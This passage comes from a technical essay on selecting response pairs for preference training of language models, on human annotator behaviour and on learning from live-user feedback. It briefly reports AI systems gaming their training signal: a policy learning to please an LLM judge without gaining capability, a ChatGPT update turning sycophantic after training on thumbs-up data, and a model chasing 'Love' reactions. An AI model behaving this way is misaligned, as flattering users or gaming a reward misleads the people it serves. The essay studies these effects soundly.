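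Nearly all of the recovery comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the gains are 0.480 with IPO and 0.536 with SimPO. On the other three tests, double Thompson sampling averages a gain of 0.012 with IPO and a loss of 0.041 with SimPO. Its scores for following precise instructions fall with both methods. The policy apparently learned to write responses that score well with a language model judge, without becoming more capable.

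The policy trained with IPO on Infomax's data collapsed, with its score on school mathematics falling from 0.758 to almost zero. This looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the data. MaxMinLCB, another rule designed to keep regret low, gained only 0.007 with each method, so changing the training method does not help every low-regret rule. Its pairs were even closer in quality than those of double Thompson sampling.

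### Collecting while the policy learns

Infomax did much better in the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, where the policy changed after every batch. The most important difference is probably that the policy there learned from a reward model, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback trained its policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Comparing two mediocre responses can improve a reward model, but DPO also makes the policy more likely to produce the better of the two, even though it is mediocre. Infomax's respectable results on RewardBench 2 fit this explanation.

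The source of the candidates also matters, and may explain why infomax held up better in the summarisation experiment, which also used DPO. The candidates there came from an improving policy, which produced fewer and fewer terrible responses for infomax to choose from. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the weakest of the 30 fixed models kept producing them for all 61,000 prompts. The range-based version of infomax used there may also have treated some predictable comparisons as uncertain.

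The gap-seeking rules depend on finding bad responses, so their success may not carry over to candidate sets with few of them. Reversed sampling lost most of its advantage when only large models supplied the candidates. APL, which also looks for a large gap, gained little over random pairs when the current policy supplied the candidates. Oh and colleagues found the same with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family as judges, and suggest that a modern policy's own samples already make good training pairs.

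Pan and colleagues give another reason to expect less from bad responses in this setting. They studied DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen responses and rejected responses drawn from the current policy. For any policy, the average of ∇ln π(y | x) over its own responses is zero, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. When β is small, the rejected responses therefore have little effect on the average update, and DPO behaves almost like imitation of the chosen responses. In their experiments, the two methods had win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts. The argument does not cover a rule that deliberately picks the policy's worst responses. None of these experiments tested reversed sampling or DeltaUCB with a policy that learns during collection.

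## What is known from real annotators and users

In most experiments so far, a reward model or a language model chose between responses in place of people. Published accounts of work with people seldom mention ensembles or Thompson sampling. Projects that pay annotators usually pair responses according to which models wrote them. Meta and Cursor, which have described how they learn from live users, rely mostly on reactions to single responses.

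### How developers pair responses for paid annotators

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model that gave two responses at every turn. Some responses were ordinary samples, and others were chosen from several samples, most often 16, because a reward model scored them highly. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta made the pairs more varied by taking the two responses from different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness.

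Newer projects also aim for variety. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the two responses in each pair come from two of 17 models. More than 6,400 annotators compared over 40,000 pairs, with three to five judging each pair.

Meta uses a pool of models for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that the alternative responses in the preference pairs come either from this pool or from a model that rewrites a response according to experts' instructions. The team then filters the pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward either for its own sake.

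The set of candidate responses can matter more than the rule for choosing among them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the responses of 21 language models. Four independent samples from one model included a response reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When the team instead asked a model to write four responses with diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60%. Policies trained on these sets learned preferences that they could not learn from independent samples, even samples from all 21 models. The team used the method to collect 233,319 human comparisons.

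In longer conversations, the choice also affects what people read next. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers normally ask for a preference only on the last turn. If they ask on every turn, the conversation usually continues with the chosen response, so a poor alternative has little effect on later turns. This is close to weak regret, which counts only the better response. When Nie and colleagues compare two models, they continue with either response at random, so that the history favours neither model. A poor response can then make later turns worse.

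### Active selection with human labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a form of active selection with human annotators. The team found human-verified pairs that their current reward model got wrong, picked similar pairs from an unverified pool, and had people check those under a strict protocol. Together with labels from language models, this stage produced about a million pairs. The method chooses among existing pairs and targets known mistakes instead of disagreement within an ensemble. It shows that active selection is workable with people, but we cannot tell from the quality of the dataset how much the selection contributed.

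Other experiments replay choices people made earlier. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, tested their method on four datasets, including Stanford Human Preferences and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They report gains of over 13% relative to other methods when labels are scarce. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also uses recorded human choices. It compares its rule with random selection, APL and the method of Das and colleagues, and takes its final scores from a reward model.

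A replay can test a rule on real human noise, but the rule can select only from pairs that people labelled when the data was collected. Nobody reads anything during a replay, so it can't measure fatigue or how users would experience the rule. None of these projects compared double Thompson sampling, BAI-TS and infomax using live human choices.

### Comparisons in live products

A user on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the message shown with ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." This suggests that at least one of the responses comes from a version OpenAI is considering for release. That would fit OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in small tests of new models.

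OpenAI does not say there whether users' choices later train a model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says only that ChatGPT trains further on users' conversations unless they opt out. None of these accounts shows whether ChatGPT picks the two responses using an ensemble, Thompson sampling or some other rule.

When a company tests two versions of a model on live users to decide which to release, it has a best-arm identification problem in which the arms are whole models. Some users get worse responses during the test so that many more get better ones afterwards, as in the experiments that Qin and Russo analyse. Serving live users therefore does not always mean minimising regret at each step.

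Meta runs similar tests without pairs. Nie and colleagues typically give the new and old versions of a model 10% of traffic each for a week and compare how much people use them. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement. A reward model preferred the other version's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. Yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% with that version. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, but this case shows a risk in relying on simulated judges. The win rate according to a reward model, which was the main measure in many of the earlier experiments, can rise while users engage less deeply.

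Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models from user behaviour much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its programming model, Composer, every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Another Cursor model, Tab, suggests the next edit and learns from whether users accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that training this way is unusual because most other providers use fixed datasets.

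Users sometimes reward responses that are not good for them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model to earn "Love" reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. Their strongest version earned 28% more of these reactions in a live test, but it scored lower for helpfulness on another reward model. Pushing the signal too far also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals for an April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Minimising regret measured by such reactions could therefore make an assistant worse.

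### What a comparison costs the reader

Best-arm identification theory assumes that every comparison costs the same. This can be true for a buyer who pays a fixed price per comparison, even when some comparisons take the annotator longer. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports paying $0.05 per sample, with each expected to take 20 seconds, or $9 an hour. If a sample took 40 seconds, the buyer would still pay $0.05, but the annotator would earn $4.50 an hour.

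Many comparisons take much longer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation so far averages about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700. An annotator therefore reads roughly 1,000 words per comparison, which takes four minutes at an ordinary speed, and then writes a short justification. Five annotators spend a total of 20 minutes reading one pair. A selection rule for paid annotation should therefore consider information per minute. A pair that is 50% more informative but takes twice as long to read is a bad choice, yet none of the selection rules described earlier considers reading time.

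Effort can also affect the answers. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a ChatGPT user says they often skip comparisons or pick at random because reading two responses on a tablet is slow. This is one person's complaint, but Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, also found that feedback tools often neglect how they benefit users. Paid annotators take shortcuts too. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. None of these sources shows that poor responses tire people more than good ones.

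Harmful responses have a more obvious downside. In part of the Anthropic project, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of the two. Wang and colleagues instead removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses from their dataset. Developers can filter the candidate list in the same way before applying a selection rule. Without a filter, infomax and double reversed Thompson sampling could show annotators more harmful text, because they often select uncertain or low-scoring responses. But a strict filter also removes comparisons that could help train a policy to avoid harm.

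### Disagreement about close pairs

People often don't repeat their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

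If a person's choices are independent and favour one response with probability p, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². The two figures then correspond to p of about 85% and 71%, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. The overall figure is still closer to the 62% of the noisy rater in Google DeepMind's 2024 experiment than to the 100% of the deterministic judge in the summarisation experiment.

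The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, but annotators often judge two responses to be equal. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with annotators from the general public on 209 pairs of responses, all written by one model. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called it a tie. Forcing annotators to choose would make their answers close to random on many of those ties.

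The model also assumes that only the difference in reward matters, so two excellent responses should be as easy to tell apart as two poor ones with the same difference. Scores from Korean annotators in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) cast some doubt on this. Two people scoring the same response from 1 to 5 agreed most often on the worst responses and least often on the best. Students who compared pairs for *RMB* (2024) agreed 86% of the time about harmlessness and 70% about helpfulness.

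These findings count against using double Thompson sampling in paid annotation, because it tends to select two strong responses. Wang and colleagues drop pairs on which annotators disagree strongly, and don't train their reward model on pairs whose average verdict is a tie. A low-regret rule would supply many such pairs, and three to five people would already have spent time on each. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores also match human ratings significantly less well when people consider the responses similar in quality.

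The best pairs for training a reward model are neither too close nor too far apart. Liu, Shi and Sun give the information that one vote provides about the weights of a linear reward. For a single weight, it is

σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)) · (difference in features)²,

where d is the difference in reward. If the features differ in proportion to the reward, this is largest when d is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. A vote then provides about 44 times as much information as one at d = 0.2. At d = 8, where the outcome is almost certain, the information falls to a twentieth of the maximum. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, likewise recommend moderate differences in reward, combined with variety in the responses.

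Some disagreement reflects firm differences in preference rather than noise. If half the population firmly prefers a religious message of condolence and the other half a secular one, the result will stay around 50% however many votes are collected, even though neither group is undecided. Distinguishing this kind of split from indecision requires several votes from the same people, or information about who they are. Noise matters less for a live user, because choosing the "wrong" one of two good responses makes almost no difference to them.

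### Statistics from adaptively chosen pairs

A developer may also want to use the collected votes to test whether one option really beats another. Standard tests assume that earlier results did not influence which pairs people saw. In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) used simulations to compare double Thompson sampling, which breaks this assumption, with uniformly random pairs. They ran 5,000 simulated studies per condition, with three or five options. The options were either equally good or differed by amounts equivalent to win rates of 55%, 65% and 75%. The researchers tested every pair of options with a chi-squared test at the 5% level.

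| | Double Thompson sampling | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | Lower | Higher |
| People who saw the best option | Almost all | As many as chance predicts |
| Power (chance of detecting a real difference) | Lower | Reached 80% with fewer people |
| False positives when all options are equal | More | Fewer |

Saxena and colleagues plot the error rates and power but do not list exact values. They found the same pattern for regret and power with rankings built from Microsoft search data. In a few of those trials, most people did not see the best option under double Thompson sampling, possibly because that option was only slightly better than the others.

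Power falls because the rule makes few comparisons between options that look poor. Adaptive choice also distorts averages, which can produce false positives. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses. A learner collects one vote and drops the first response if it loses. If it wins, the learner collects one more vote. The first response ends with a win rate of 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. Its average win rate is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%, because the learner stops collecting votes after an early loss, so later wins cannot offset it.

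Votes on adaptively chosen pairs can still be useful for training. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the rule for choosing pairs depends only on earlier votes, a Bayesian learner can update its beliefs exactly as it would with random pairs. But averages, p-values and confidence intervals can be wrong if they are calculated without accounting for how the learner chose the pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun write that valid methods for adaptive comparisons from varied annotators remain "largely open".

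Giving more weight to pairs that the rule rarely selects can correct the averages only if every relevant pair had some chance of being shown. In the earlier ensemble of three reward models, double Thompson sampling never showed the pair C and D, so no weighting could recover how people would have compared them.

A simple precaution is to choose a small share of pairs at random and keep them for testing. In the graded datasets, where random pairs had about four times the regret of double Thompson sampling, making 10% of pairs random would raise average regret only from 0.21 to about 0.28. Standard tests would be valid on that tenth of the data, but with far fewer votes they could detect only fairly large differences.
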